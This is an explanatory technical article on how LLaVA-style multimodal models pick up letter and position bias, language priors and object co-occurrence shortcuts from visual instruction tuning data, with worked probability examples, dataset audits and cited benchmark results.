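# Position bias and spurious correlations that multimodal models learn from visual instruction tuning

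## How LLaVA-style models are trained, and what counts as a dataset bias

A large multimodal model (also called an MLLM, LVLM or VLM) is a language model joined to an image encoder so that it can give text answers about images. Developers usually connect an existing text-only language model to an existing image encoder, then fine-tune the combination on hundreds of thousands of examples, each consisting of an image, an instruction and the desired answer. This fine-tuning is called visual instruction tuning.

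The training examples contain patterns that have nothing to do with looking at images. One answer letter may be correct more often than the others. Some objects almost always appear in photographs with certain other objects, and the wording of some questions reveals the answer. A model that learns these patterns will do well on test questions that follow them and badly on those that don't.

Much of the research on this problem uses the LLaVA family of models. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original version. Half a year later, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented LLaVA-1.5, which other researchers adopted as a baseline.

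### From a photograph to an answer

A LLaVA-style model might receive a photograph of a family at dinner and the question "Is there a dining table in the image?" Its vision encoder turns the photograph into vectors. LLaVA's encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with their captions. The CLIP version in LLaVA-1.5 divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into squares 14 pixels wide and produces one vector per square, 576 in all.

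The language model cannot use these vectors as they stand, because they do not lie in the space in which it represents words. A small network called the projector converts them. In the original LLaVA it is a single matrix $W$:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $g$ is the vision encoder, $Z_v$ holds the encoder's vectors, and $H_v$ holds the converted vectors, which have the same number of dimensions as the language model's word vectors. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a two-layer network.

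The base language model, Vicuna, then processes the converted image vectors and the words of the question as one sequence. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. If "Yes" gets the highest probability, it becomes the first token of the answer. The model repeats this process until it produces a stop marker.

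This design doesn't force the answer to depend on the image. Vicuna could answer text questions before it was connected to CLIP, and it can still produce plausible answers from the words alone. The language prior is the answer a model would give based only on the question's wording. For example, most people would guess "a table" if asked what the people in a photograph are sitting around, even without seeing it.

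### Two stages of training

For the first stage, Liu and colleagues filtered a web collection of captioned images down to 595,000 pairs. Each instruction asks for a brief description of the image, and the target answer is the original caption. Training updates only the projector's weights, while CLIP and Vicuna stay frozen. The projector learns to convert image vectors into a form that Vicuna, which has never received them before, can use.

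The second stage is the visual instruction tuning itself, which trains both the projector and Vicuna while CLIP stays frozen. The original LLaVA chatbot used 158,000 examples based on pictures from COCO, a large set of annotated everyday photographs. A text-only version of GPT-4 or ChatGPT wrote the questions and answers from captions and object coordinates, without receiving the pictures. LLaVA-1.5 keeps the two stages, with 558,000 pairs for the first and a mixture of 665,000 examples for the second, much of it from existing question-answering datasets.

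Because CLIP stays frozen throughout training, anything the model learns from the instruction data must be stored in the projector or in Vicuna. A biased answer from the finished model does not necessarily come from that data, however. It may come from CLIP or from patterns Vicuna had already learned from text.

Both stages minimise the same quantity, the negative log-probability of the desired answer:

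$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta\left(x_i \mid X_v,\, X_{\text{instruct},<i},\, X_{\text{a},<i}\right)$$

The $x_i$ are the $L$ tokens of the answer, $X_{\text{instruct},<i}$ and $X_{\text{a},<i}$ are the instruction and answer tokens before $x_i$, and $\theta$ is the set of weights trained in that stage. The instruction is part of the input, but only answer tokens and stop markers count towards the loss. A correct token adds about 0.11 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.9, and about 1.39 if the model gave it probability 0.25. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

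The formula has no term for how the model produced its answer. Suppose one model outputs "Yes" for the dinner photograph because of the tabletop and another does so because of the faces. If they assign "Yes" the same probability, they have the same loss.

### Answers that are one token long

The original LLaVA was trained mostly on conversations and long descriptions, and it did poorly on benchmarks that require single-word answers. It also tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions, which Liu and colleagues attributed to a lack of such questions in its training data. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) measured this tendency in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* by asking LLaVA whether particular objects were in an image. The right answer was "no" half the time. When they chose the absent objects at random, LLaVA answered "yes" to 95 percent of the questions and got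 54 percent right.

For LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues added question-answering data and attached a fixed sentence to each question specifying the form of the answer. Open questions with short answers used "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." Multiple-choice questions used "Answer with the option's letter from the given choices directly." On MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions, adding one dataset of short answers raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 809.6 to 1197.0, and adding the format sentence raised it to 1323.8. These gains fit their explanation of the "yes" habit, but better image perception would also raise the score.

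The format sentences matter because they make the answers shorter. A description of a dinner party may run to a hundred tokens, many of which follow from grammar and the preceding words. The answer to a lettered question is just a letter, such as "C", and a stop marker. Whatever the model works out from the picture, the question and the four options affects the loss through the probability of that one letter, and the model can raise that probability somewhat just by favouring letters that are often correct. Liu and colleagues used the same format sentence when testing on ScienceQA, MMBench and SEED-Bench, so a habit tied to the letters could well affect the scores.

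### Tables and people

A dataset bias is a regularity in a dataset that does not follow from the task. For example, dining tables might nearly always appear with people in the training images. The presence of people then predicts the answer "yes" to "Is there a dining table in the image?", even though the correct answer depends only on whether there is a table. This kind of relationship between a feature and the answer is a spurious correlation. A model that relies on it, answering "yes" when there are people and "no" when there are none, has learned a shortcut.

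Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, sort images into four groups by whether the object and the misleading cue are present. Applied to the tables, the scheme shows where the shortcut goes wrong:

| | People in the image | No people in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Dining table in the image | Shortcut gives "yes", correct | Shortcut gives "no" and misses the table |
| No dining table in the image | Shortcut gives "yes" and reports a table that is not there | Shortcut gives "no", correct |

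Object hallucination is reporting an object that is not in the image. The two groups in which the shortcut fails contain bias-conflicting examples, where the spurious feature suggests the wrong answer. These examples can be so rare that they barely affect average accuracy. If 95 percent of the test images with tables show people, and 95 percent of those without tables show nobody, a model that used only the table to decide whether people were present would score 95 percent overall but zero on images with tables and no people. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

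Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-HalBench*, put the same idea into a causal diagram. The image $X$ ought to determine the answer $Y$ directly, $X \rightarrow Y$. But the tendency of certain objects to appear together, $C$, affects both the image and the answer, which creates a second path, $X \leftarrow C \rightarrow Y$. In one of their examples, a model might fail to recognise a pair of skis under a bear's paw because there is no person nearby. To estimate how much the second path affects an answer, they replace one object in a photograph with an unlikely one and ask the model again about the unchanged objects.

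Their $C$ covers both the statistics of the training set and the model's tendency to follow them. The abstract of *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) also blurs this distinction by describing spurious correlations as something that fine-tuning can cause. It is better to use "correlation" for the data and "shortcut" for the model, because the claim that one leads to the other needs evidence.

The table example is made up but not arbitrary. In images containing a dining table, Li and colleagues found that on average 56 percent of the objects LLaVA wrongly reported were among the ten, out of 80 object categories, that most often appear with tables in COCO. This may reflect a learned shortcut from tables to those objects, or simply how common the objects are. Across images in general, 46 percent of the wrongly reported objects were among the ten most common overall, and common objects tend to be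 common near tables too. COCO's labels are also incomplete. Hosseini and colleagues excluded dining tables from their hallucination results because tables in COCO images are often not annotated, so a table counted as hallucinated may well be real.

### Position and letter

Multiple-choice questions introduce a different bias. Suppose the question about the dinner photograph is "What is in the middle of the table?" and the options are A. a vase, B. a laptop, C. a cake and D. a cat. The correct answer is the cake. If a model answers "A", and still answers "A" after the vase and the cake swap places in the list, its choice does not depend on what the options say. Any such preference is option bias, which many papers call selection bias or, loosely, position bias.

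Swapping the contents cannot reveal what the model prefers, because the option labelled "A" is still the one at the top. The preference may be for the place in the list, which is position bias in the strict sense, or for the label, which is letter bias (papers often say token bias). To separate them one has to keep the options where they are and run the labels backwards:

| Labels from top to bottom | Choice under pure position bias (first place) | Choice under pure letter bias ("A") |
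|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | Top option, the vase | Top option, the vase |
| D, C, B, A | Top option, the vase, now labelled D | Bottom option, the cat, now labelled A |

Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, compared these two labellings on questions that require fine distinctions, such as between two species of blackbird. They spread the correct answers evenly over the four options. On their hard bird questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 chose "A" nearly three times as often as "A" was correct, whether "A" was at the top or the bottom, so its preference was mainly for the letter. This preference was hardly visible on easy questions. By contrast, the smaller and newer Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose "D" far too often on hard questions when "D" came first, which suggests that both the label and its position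 affected its choices.

In ordinary training data, the options are always labeled A to D in order, so a preference for the letter "A" can't be distinguished from a preference for the first position. If the first option is correct too often, both preferences lower the loss equally.

### The central claim, and why it concerns an old model

Yang, Liu and Wei (2025), in *Data Selection Matters*, claim that models tend to learn the position bias and spurious correlations in an instruction dataset, whether they are trained on the full dataset or on a subset chosen by existing data selection methods. They propose their own selection method as a remedy.

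Subsets matter because researchers have good reasons to train on them. Lee, Li and Hwang (2024), in *Concept-skill Transferability-based Data Selection for Large Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on a selected fifth of its mixture and kept 97.4 percent of the full-data performance on standard benchmarks, compared with 95.8 percent for a random fifth. These averages don't show whether the smaller set has the same skewed letters and crowded tables.

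LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and is well behind current models. Researchers still use it because its data and code are public and because retraining it takes little compute. Liu and colleagues needed about a day on eight A100 processors. An experimenter can therefore change the instruction data, retrain the model and see how the bias changes. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) still uses the LLaVA-1.5 recipe as one of its baselines.

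Similar tests on newer models give similar results. Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs Understand Order?*, report that the predictions of fourteen multimodal models are sensitive to the order of the answer choices. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, gave each question in six orderings and counted the questions on which the content of a model's answer changed at least once. This happened on 27 percent of questions for the open model Qwen3.5-VL 27B, 29 percent for InternVL3.5 38B and 45 percent for Kimi-VL. Two of their three option-order datasets contain no images, though, so these rates reflect the language half of the models more than vision.

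Hosseini and colleagues tested how accompanying objects affect Qwen3.5-9B's object recognition in COCO photographs. The model recognised objects 96.9 percent of the time when a cue, such as another object that usually appears with them, was present and 86.4 percent when it was absent. For each object, they chose the cue with the largest effect, so the ten-point gap reflects the strongest cues they found, not typical ones. Neither they nor Paruchuri and colleagues retrained these models on altered data, which would tie the behaviour to instruction tuning.

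## Where the biases lie in the instruction data

LLaVA-1.5's instruction mixture combines ten sources, which differ in the regularities a model could learn from them. The sizes below come from Liu and colleagues. For the question-answering datasets, they merged all questions about the same image into one conversation, so there are more questions than entries.

| Source | Entries | Typical task | Regularity it can carry |
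|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-written LLaVA data | 158,000 | Conversation, description and reasoning about COCO photographs | Objects that appear together; questions about things present |
| Visual Genome | 86,000 | Locating or describing a region | Every phrase fits something in the image |
| VQAv2 | 83,000 | Short answers | Common answers to each type of question |
| OCR-VQA | 80,000 | Questions about book covers | A few question templates |
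| GQA | 72,000 | Short answers about objects and their positions | Common answers to each type of question |
| A-OKVQA | 66,000 | Multiple choice | Uneven letters; implausible wrong options |
| RefCOCO | 48,000 | Locating or describing a region | Every phrase fits something in the image |
| ShareGPT | 40,000 | Text-only conversation | Answers that never depend on an image |
| TextCaps | 22,000 | Captions for images containing text | Words from the image already in the instruction |
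| OK-VQA | 9,000 | Short answers that need outside knowledge | Answers that knowledge alone can supply |

The last column lists possible biases, and the evidence for them varies a lot. Some are visible in the instructions. In Hugging Face's *llava v1 5 mix10k qa*, a public sample of the mixture, the TextCaps instructions include a list of words that software has read from the image, so a model could write part of the caption without using the image. OCR-VQA has repetitive questions, such as "Who wrote this book?", but an author's name is hard to guess from that wording.

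Because the sources differ, choosing a subset can change the dataset's biases as well as its size. Lee and colleagues found that ranking examples by a single score and keeping one part of the ranking would give a subset dominated by a few tasks. A subset with twice the share of A-OKVQA would also have twice the share of lettered answers.

### Which letters are correct

A-OKVQA, which makes up a tenth of the mixture, is the only source whose format sentence calls for an option's letter, so it is the place to look for any skew in the letters.

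*A-OKVQA* (2022), which introduced the dataset, lists 17,100 training questions. The count grew to 66,000 because Liu and colleagues repeated each question once per answer option to make up for the shortage of multiple-choice data. Four copies of each question would come to about 68,000, and merging questions that share an image would lower the total slightly.

The paper does not specify whether the copies of each A-OKVQA question list the options in different orders. If each copy shifts the options by one place, the correct answer appears once under every letter, so the letters are exactly balanced however skewed the original data was. If the copies are identical, the model trains on the same skewed data four times.

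Two public datasets on the data-sharing site Hugging Face suggest that the answer options did move. One appears to be built from the LLaVA-1.5 mixture. For the question "What animal will most likely eat this meal?", it lists cow, elephant, human and bird, so the correct answer, human, is C. The other, *v3v 200 smoke output*, labels the question as an A-OKVQA training item and lists elephant, human, bird and cow, which makes human B. The sequence is the same but starts at a different point. Both datasets also include a question about where a driver has to go, and the answer "turn right" is C in one and D in the other. Copies of a question with rotated options would look like this, but two questions are too few to prove that the options were rotated.

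The letter counts in the first eleven rows of the LLaVA-derived dataset also don't show whether correct answers favor certain letters. Those rows contain 66 lettered questions, and the correct answer is A 17 times, B 10 times, C 22 times and D 17 times. If all four letters were equally likely, differences at least this large would still appear in about 22 percent of samples of this size. Anyone with the full file could count all 66,000 entries in a few seconds.

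The result would matter for the claim by Yang, Liu and Wei that models inherit position bias from instruction data. If the copies are full rotations, any preference for a letter in a model trained on the whole LLaVA-1.5 mixture must come from something other than A-OKVQA's letter counts. A subset could still be skewed, since a selection method may keep some copies of a question and drop others.

Even when answers are placed at random, some letters can be correct more often than others because questions have different numbers of options. *Learn to Explain* (2022) reports that 52 percent of the questions in ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, have two options, 24 percent have three, and the rest have four or five. If the correct answer is equally likely to be any of the options, "A" is correct in half of the two-option questions, a third of the three-option questions and about a quarter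 of the rest, which makes 40 percent overall. "B" is also correct in 40 percent of questions, "C" in about 14 percent and "D" in about 6 percent.

LLaVA-1.5 uses ScienceQA only as a test, so this skew can't have affected its training, but it could raise the score of a model that prefers early letters. A skew in training data does seem to make models prefer some letters. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) trained text-only Qwen and Llama models on two-option questions, then tested them on ten-option questions with the correct letters spread evenly. Both models chose "A" and "B" too often. After training on ten-option questions, their choices were close to even.

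### Multiple-choice questions written by models

Developers increasingly use models to write training questions, and models don't spread the correct answers evenly. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, measured this on three tasks:

- Ten language models wrote questions about mathematics, chemistry, history, geography and biology, 200 per subject.
- The same ten models wrote reading-comprehension questions on 30 BBC news articles, 16 per article.
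- Five multimodal models wrote 16 questions about each of 30 images. To avoid pictures that the models might have seen in training, Tang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro describe COCO photographs and then generate abstract images from the descriptions.

Each question had four options and a stated correct answer. If $p_i$ is the share of correct answers in position $i$ and $K$ is the number of options, their two measures are:

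$$\text{BSD} = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|p_i-\frac{1}{K}\right|, \qquad \text{RStd} = K\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(p_i-\frac{1}{K}\right)^2}$$

BSD and RStd are both zero when the correct answers are spread evenly across the positions. With four options, BSD reaches its maximum of 1.5 and RStd its maximum of 1.73 when every correct answer is in the same position. Half of BSD is the share of questions whose correct answer would have to move to make the spread even.

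In *VietMed-MCQ* (2026), a model-written set of questions on Vietnamese traditional medicine, the correct answer is A in 22.4 percent of questions, B in 50.3, C in 20.1 and D in 7.2. A model that always chose "B" would score 50 percent. BSD is 0.026 + 0.253 + 0.049 + 0.178, or about 0.51, so about a quarter of the answers would have to move to other letters to make all four equally common.

Four of the five multimodal models that Tang and colleagues tested were more skewed than that by BSD:

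| Model writing questions about images | BSD | RStd |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (image version) | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 0.49 | 0.67 |

The most common letter depends on the model family. Llama models use "A" most often for subject questions and image questions, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tend towards "B", and Gemini models tend towards "B" and "C". Almost all the models use "D" too rarely. Tang and colleagues report that chance would produce skews this large less than once in a thousand cases. The skews are large, but the test treats the questions as independent even though each model wrote many of them in a single response, so the reported probabilities are probably too small.

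The effect of images is harder to judge because only Gemini 3 Pro was tested on all three tasks. Its BSD was 0.66 on subject questions, 0.57 on news articles and 0.55 on images. Tang and colleagues also conclude that models trained to reason are less biased. That is true of the Qwen pairs, but on news articles DeepSeek's reasoning model had a BSD of 0.85, compared with 0.76 for its non-reasoning model.

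When asked for four unlabelled options, nine of the ten language models put the correct answer first more often than they did with lettered ones. For DeepSeek's reasoning model, the share rose from 28.5 to 55.2 percent. So the ordering bias in these models doesn't depend on the letters, and including letters reduces it.

A model writing a multiple-choice question seems to partly choose the position of the correct answer before it writes the options. A small classifier could predict that position better than chance from a model's internal state while the model was still writing the question. When Tang and colleagues altered that state in Llama-3.2-3B, up to 22 percent of the answers that had been "A" became "B", compared with 8 to 10 percent for random changes of the same size. The alterations sometimes changed the question too, so they didn't affect only the position.

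Other model-written sets have a similar skew. In *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025), GPT-4o wrote three sets of questions and put the correct answer under "B" or "C" around 80 percent of the time. The paper suggests that GPT-4o may have learned this from training questions with the same skew. If so, new models trained on its questions would learn the skew too.

None of this applies to the GPT-written part of LLaVA-1.5, which is free-form text without lettered options. It matters for later datasets in which a model also writes the options, but developers can easily remove the skew there by shuffling the options afterward. *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* rotated each question's correct answer through all four positions, so each position held exactly a quarter of the correct answers.

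Asking the model to balance its answers is less reliable. When asked, DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to an even spread on articles, as did Gemini 3 Pro on images, but smaller models still had difficulty. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models to match stated probabilities. This made answer positions more even in most of the models but also produced more questions in an unusable format.

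### Answers that follow from the question

Shuffling the options does not fix questions that a model can answer from the text alone. The LLaVA-derived dataset on Hugging Face contains several such questions from A-OKVQA. One asks what could be beneath the grates in a street and offers sewer, Oz, second city and mole people. Another asks what kind of payment a bus requires and offers volunteer, debt, fare and donation.

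Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish two ways a model can answer without the image. It may use knowledge from its earlier training, which makes the sewer question easy even for a model that has never seen A-OKVQA. Or it may use statistics of the dataset, such as "2" being the usual answer to counting questions, which it can learn only from data with that pattern.

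Researchers knew about such patterns long before LLaVA. The original VQA dataset of 2015 came with baselines that received only the question. *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms* (2017) describes a later dataset built with some care to avoid dominant answers, but four answers still covered more than 85 percent of its questions about scenes.

Brown and colleagues describe two early responses. VQAv2, the version in LLaVA-1.5's mixture, pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers, to discourage models from answering from the question alone. VQA-CP detects this habit by redistributing the questions so that the common answers in the training set differ from those in the test set. A model that has learned to say "white" whenever a question asks about colour will do badly on the test.

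VQAv2 pairs each question with two images that have different answers, but some answers can still be more common than others across questions. For example, three invented counting questions might have the answers 2 and 1, 2 and 3, and 2 and 4. The wording of each question doesn't determine its answer, but "2" is correct in three of the six cases and every other number in only one, so a model that always answers "2" to "How many" does better than one that guesses among the four numbers. The pairing also fails if a training subset keeps only one of the two images.

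### Objects that appear together

More than half of the mixture's entries use COCO photographs. These entries come from the GPT-written data, VQAv2, A-OKVQA, RefCOCO and OK-VQA, which add up to 364,000. These sources therefore share COCO's combinations of objects. If most of COCO's dining tables have people around them, adding another COCO-based source gives the model more questions about the same kind of scene, but few pictures of empty tables.

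The GPT-written data may strengthen these combinations, because the model that wrote it could not check its text against the pictures. Given a caption about a family dinner and coordinates for people, a table and cups, it has to write a detailed description or a conversation. It may well mention plates and forks, because texts about dinners usually do. If the picture has no forks, the target answer contains a hallucinated object of a kind that often appears with the others.

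How often this happened is uncertain. Liu and colleagues accept that the detailed descriptions may contain a small amount of invented content, but doubt that it explains most of the hallucination in LLaVA. Hallucination fell considerably when they raised the image resolution, even though the training text still had its errors. They suggest that the larger problem is that the descriptions include correct details the model can't make out at low resolution. If a fork is only a blur in the input, training the model to report it in effect trains the model to guess, and the surrounding objects are the best basis for a guess. On this account, even accurate descriptions can teach a model to rely on which objects usually appear together.

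### Questions about things that are there

The GPT model wrote questions from a list of the objects in a picture, so it was likely to ask mostly about those objects. It could still ask about absent objects, but nothing in its input suggested which ones.

In the 134,000 entries from RefCOCO and Visual Genome, a typical instruction is to give the coordinates of the region described by a phrase such as "sink" or "eye of the dog". The region always exists, so the correct response is never that the object is missing. These entries don't train a model to say "yes", but they do reward it for assuming that whatever the instruction mentions is in the picture.

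Because of the same tendency, a model can do well on yes/no questions by favoring "yes". If four out of five questions about whether an object is present have the answer "yes", a model that always says "yes" gets 80 percent right. An imbalance like this could have contributed to the original LLaVA's tendency to answer "yes", but Liu and colleagues don't report how often "yes" was correct in its training data. VQAv2 and GQA supplied many more yes/no questions, including "Are there mountains in the photo?" and "Does the man wear a cap?" Getting an even split takes deliberate work. The 2017 analysis generated object-presence questions until exactly half had the answer "no".

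### How to audit a dataset

Anyone with the file can look for most of these regularities. The easiest check is to count how often each letter is correct, separately for questions with two, three and four options, so that unevenness caused by the number of options, as in ScienceQA, isn't confused with careless placement of the correct answers.

The next check compares how common an answer is overall, $P(a)$, with how common it is for one type of question, $P(a \mid t)$. The opening words of a question can serve as its type. Here is an audit of 1,000 questions with invented numbers:

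| Question begins | Questions | Most common answer | Share of all answers | Share within the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there | 400 | "yes", 300 times | 30% | 75% |
| How many | 300 | "2", 150 times | 15% | 50% |
| What colour | 300 | "white", 120 times | 12% | 40% |

A model that gives the same answer to every question can score at most 30 percent, by always answering "yes". A model that reads only the opening words of each question and gives the most common answer for that question type gets 300 + 150 + 120 = 570 right, or 57 percent.

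Only part of the 27-point difference is bias, because "yes" is not a sensible answer to "How many". Suppose the only answers are "yes" and "no" for the first type, 1, 2 and 3 for the second, and white, red and black for the third. If all the answers within a type were equally common, guessing from the opening words would still give 200 + 100 + 100 correct answers, or 40 percent. The remaining 17 points come from the uneven distribution of answers, which a developer could fix.

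A question's opening words don't include every clue to its answer. A question about the colour of a banana has a likely answer, but "What colour" alone doesn't reveal it. Brown and colleagues therefore train a language model, Qwen2-7B, on full questions and answers without the images. They split a dataset into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every question has been tested once. They then subtract the score the same model gets without this training. The difference estimates what the model learned from patterns in the dataset rather than what it already knew.

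They designed the method for benchmarks, and the results vary widely:

| Benchmark | Text-only score before training | After training on the other parts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which test spatial understanding, use question templates. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting answers are "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while a bookcase is the answer in none of the 42 that mention one. MMMU, a set of college-level questions, has almost no gain, yet GPT-4o answers 52.3 percent of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. On MMMU, the model mostly uses knowledge it already has, so balancing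 the answers would not help much.

Training data made from the same templates as a benchmark has the same patterns. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 VSI-Bench-style questions generated from other scenes. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 points without it. Most of the apparent improvement in spatial understanding was therefore possible without seeing the video.

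If the method is applied to LLaVA-1.5's mixture, all questions about one image should stay in the same part of the data split. Otherwise, if A-OKVQA has four copies of every question, the copies could land in different parts and the text-only model could memorize the answer. On VSI-Bench, grouping the questions by scene lowered the gain only slightly, from 17.9 to 17.0 points, but VSI-Bench doesn't repeat its questions in this way.

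A text-only model also can't detect patterns that involve the image. Suppose that 100 of the 400 invented "Is there" questions are "Is there a dining table in the image?" and the pictures divide as follows:

| | People | No people |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 60 | 10 |
| No table | 10 | 20 |

The wording is the same every time, so a text-only model can do no better than always saying "yes", which is right 70 times. A model that looks only for people and says "yes" when it finds them is right 80 times. To find this pattern, an auditor needs fairly complete object labels for the pictures and has to count the four groups. COCO's labels for dining tables are not complete enough for this.

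## How training turns regularities in the data into model behaviour

When some answer letters are correct more often than others in the training data, the effect on the model's answers depends on how much the model can work out from the image and the question.

### Frequency times likelihood

Let $e$ be the evidence a model uses, meaning everything it has extracted from the image, the question and the options. The model gives each letter $a$ a probability $q(a \mid e)$. Many training questions provide much the same evidence, yet their correct letters can differ. If $P(a \mid e)$ is the share of these questions for which $a$ is correct, their average loss is

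$$-\sum_a P(a \mid e)\,\log q(a \mid e)$$

This is lowest when $q(a \mid e) = P(a \mid e)$. If C is correct for 70 percent of the questions that look alike to the model, the model does best by giving C a probability of 0.7. Bayes' rule splits this target into two factors:

$$P(a \mid e) \propto P(a)\,P(e \mid a)$$

$P(a)$ is how often the letter $a$ is correct in the training data. The likelihood $P(e \mid a)$ is how probable the evidence $e$ would be if $a$ were the correct letter.

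Suppose A is correct in 40 percent of the training questions, B in 25, C in 20 and D in 15, and the right answer to a new question is D. The table shows the probabilities that minimise the loss, depending on how strongly the evidence favours D over each other letter:

| Evidence for D | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| 2 to 1 | 35% | 22% | 17% | 26% |
| 50 to 1 | 5% | 3% | 2% | 90% |

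When the evidence favours D over A by 50 to 1, D scores 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 against 0.40 for A, so the model answers "D". At 2 to 1, D scores 0.30, so the model answers "A". D overtakes A only when the evidence favours it by more than 0.40/0.15, or about 2.67 to 1. If all four letters were equally common, D would overtake A whenever the evidence favoured it at all.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a letter preference works like a fixed amount added to that letter's logit. The preference for A over D adds ln(0.40/0.15), or about 0.98. On the same scale, evidence of 50 to 1 adds 3.9, and evidence of 2 to 1 adds only 0.69.

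An inherited letter preference should therefore show mainly on hard questions. On those questions, it can look stronger than the skew in the training data that caused it, because models usually output the most probable letter. If "A" was the most common correct answer in training, at 40 percent, a model with no useful evidence would answer "A" every time.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues found that option bias grows as questions get harder. This doesn't show that the preference came from the instruction data, because a preference that Vicuna already had would also matter most on hard questions.

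*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) tested whether letter preferences behave like the frequency term in the formula. It estimated each model's letter preference on 5 percent of the questions and used the estimate on the rest. When reordering the options changed a model's answers, the answers that changed leaned towards the letters the estimate favoured. Dividing out the estimated preference made the letter choices more even, but the answers changed almost as often as before. A fixed preference thus seems to explain which letters gain when answers change, but not how often answers change.

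The same arithmetic applies to objects. In the invented audit of 100 questions about dining tables, 60 of the 70 pictures with people contained a table, as did 10 of the 30 without people. The odds of a table are therefore 6 to 1 when people are present and 1 to 2 when they are not. Suppose the rest of the picture favours "no" by 3 to 1, perhaps because the place where a table might stand is dark. If this evidence is independent of the presence of people, given the answer, the combined odds of a table are 2 to 1 with people and 1 to 6 without, so the model should say "yes" in the first case and "no" in the second.

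For pictures like those in the training data, this is the best use of what the model can detect. It becomes a problem when people and tables no longer appear together.

The derivation describes a model that has fully minimised its loss, but LLaVA-1.5 goes through its instruction data only once, and learning letter frequencies lowers the loss only slightly. In the example, knowing the frequencies reduces the average loss on a question with no useful evidence from 1.39 to 1.32. The formula therefore gives the direction in which training pushes a model, and only experiments can show how far the model moves.

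### Why easy features come first

Training uses gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in that weight would affect the loss. If a model starts by giving every letter a probability of 0.25, the average push on a letter's logit is its frequency minus 0.25. In the example, that is +0.15 for A and −0.10 for D. These pushes don't depend on the picture, so they add up from the first training steps. The weights needed to recognise a cake in the middle of a table improve only through questions where such details matter.

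A toy example shows how an easy cue can limit how much a model learns from a harder one. Suppose a model chooses between "yes" and "no" by adding two weighted cues. Both cues always point to the right answer in training, but the easier one has strength 3 and the harder one has strength 1. Gradient descent changes each cue's weight in proportion to its strength, and the cue's influence on the answer is its weight multiplied by its strength. The stronger cue's influence therefore grows nine times as fast. Once the model's answers are nearly always right, the loss is close to zero and the weights barely change. If the cues disagree in a later test, the model follows the stronger one.

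Bias-conflicting training examples, in which the strong cue gives the wrong answer, can correct a model's reliance on that cue because the loss on them stays high. But if such examples are rare, they appear in few training steps.

Research on text models has found many such shortcuts. For example, models that judge whether one sentence follows from another often rely on how many words the two share. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, created an extreme case by adding a marker to the start of every negative film review and no positive one, then fine-tuning a small Qwen model on the reviews. On a test set balanced so that the marker did not predict sentiment, the model's accuracy fell from 87 percent before fine-tuning to about 51 percent after. The original score shows that a model can judge sentiment from the reviews alone, but the fine-tuned model had learned to rely on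 the marker instead.

Few real datasets contain a cue that predicts the answer perfectly. Sun and Troitskii suspect that shortcuts in ordinary datasets are weaker patterns than the task itself, and they try to remove these shortcuts by discarding the smaller components of the weight changes. Whether a model relies on an easy feature also depends on how reliably that feature predicts the answer.

### Letter preferences after fine-tuning on text

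In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied option bias in two text-only models, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, after fine-tuning. The training target was just the correct letter, as it is for A-OKVQA in LLaVA-1.5. One of their datasets was MMLU, which contains exam questions in 57 subjects.

One experiment on trained models moved the correct answer of every test question to A and measured accuracy, then did the same for each other letter. Without option bias, accuracy would hardly change. LLaMA2-7B scored 54.6 percent on the original test, 65.7 percent when every correct answer was A, and 45.6 percent when every correct answer was B.

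The changes don't follow the letter frequencies in the training data:

| Letter | Share of correct answers in MMLU training data | Change for LLaMA2-7B, in points | Change for LLaMA2-13B, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22.2% | +11.1 | −4.4 |
| B | 25.8% | −9.0 | +5.4 |
| C | 26.9% | +3.8 | −2.9 |
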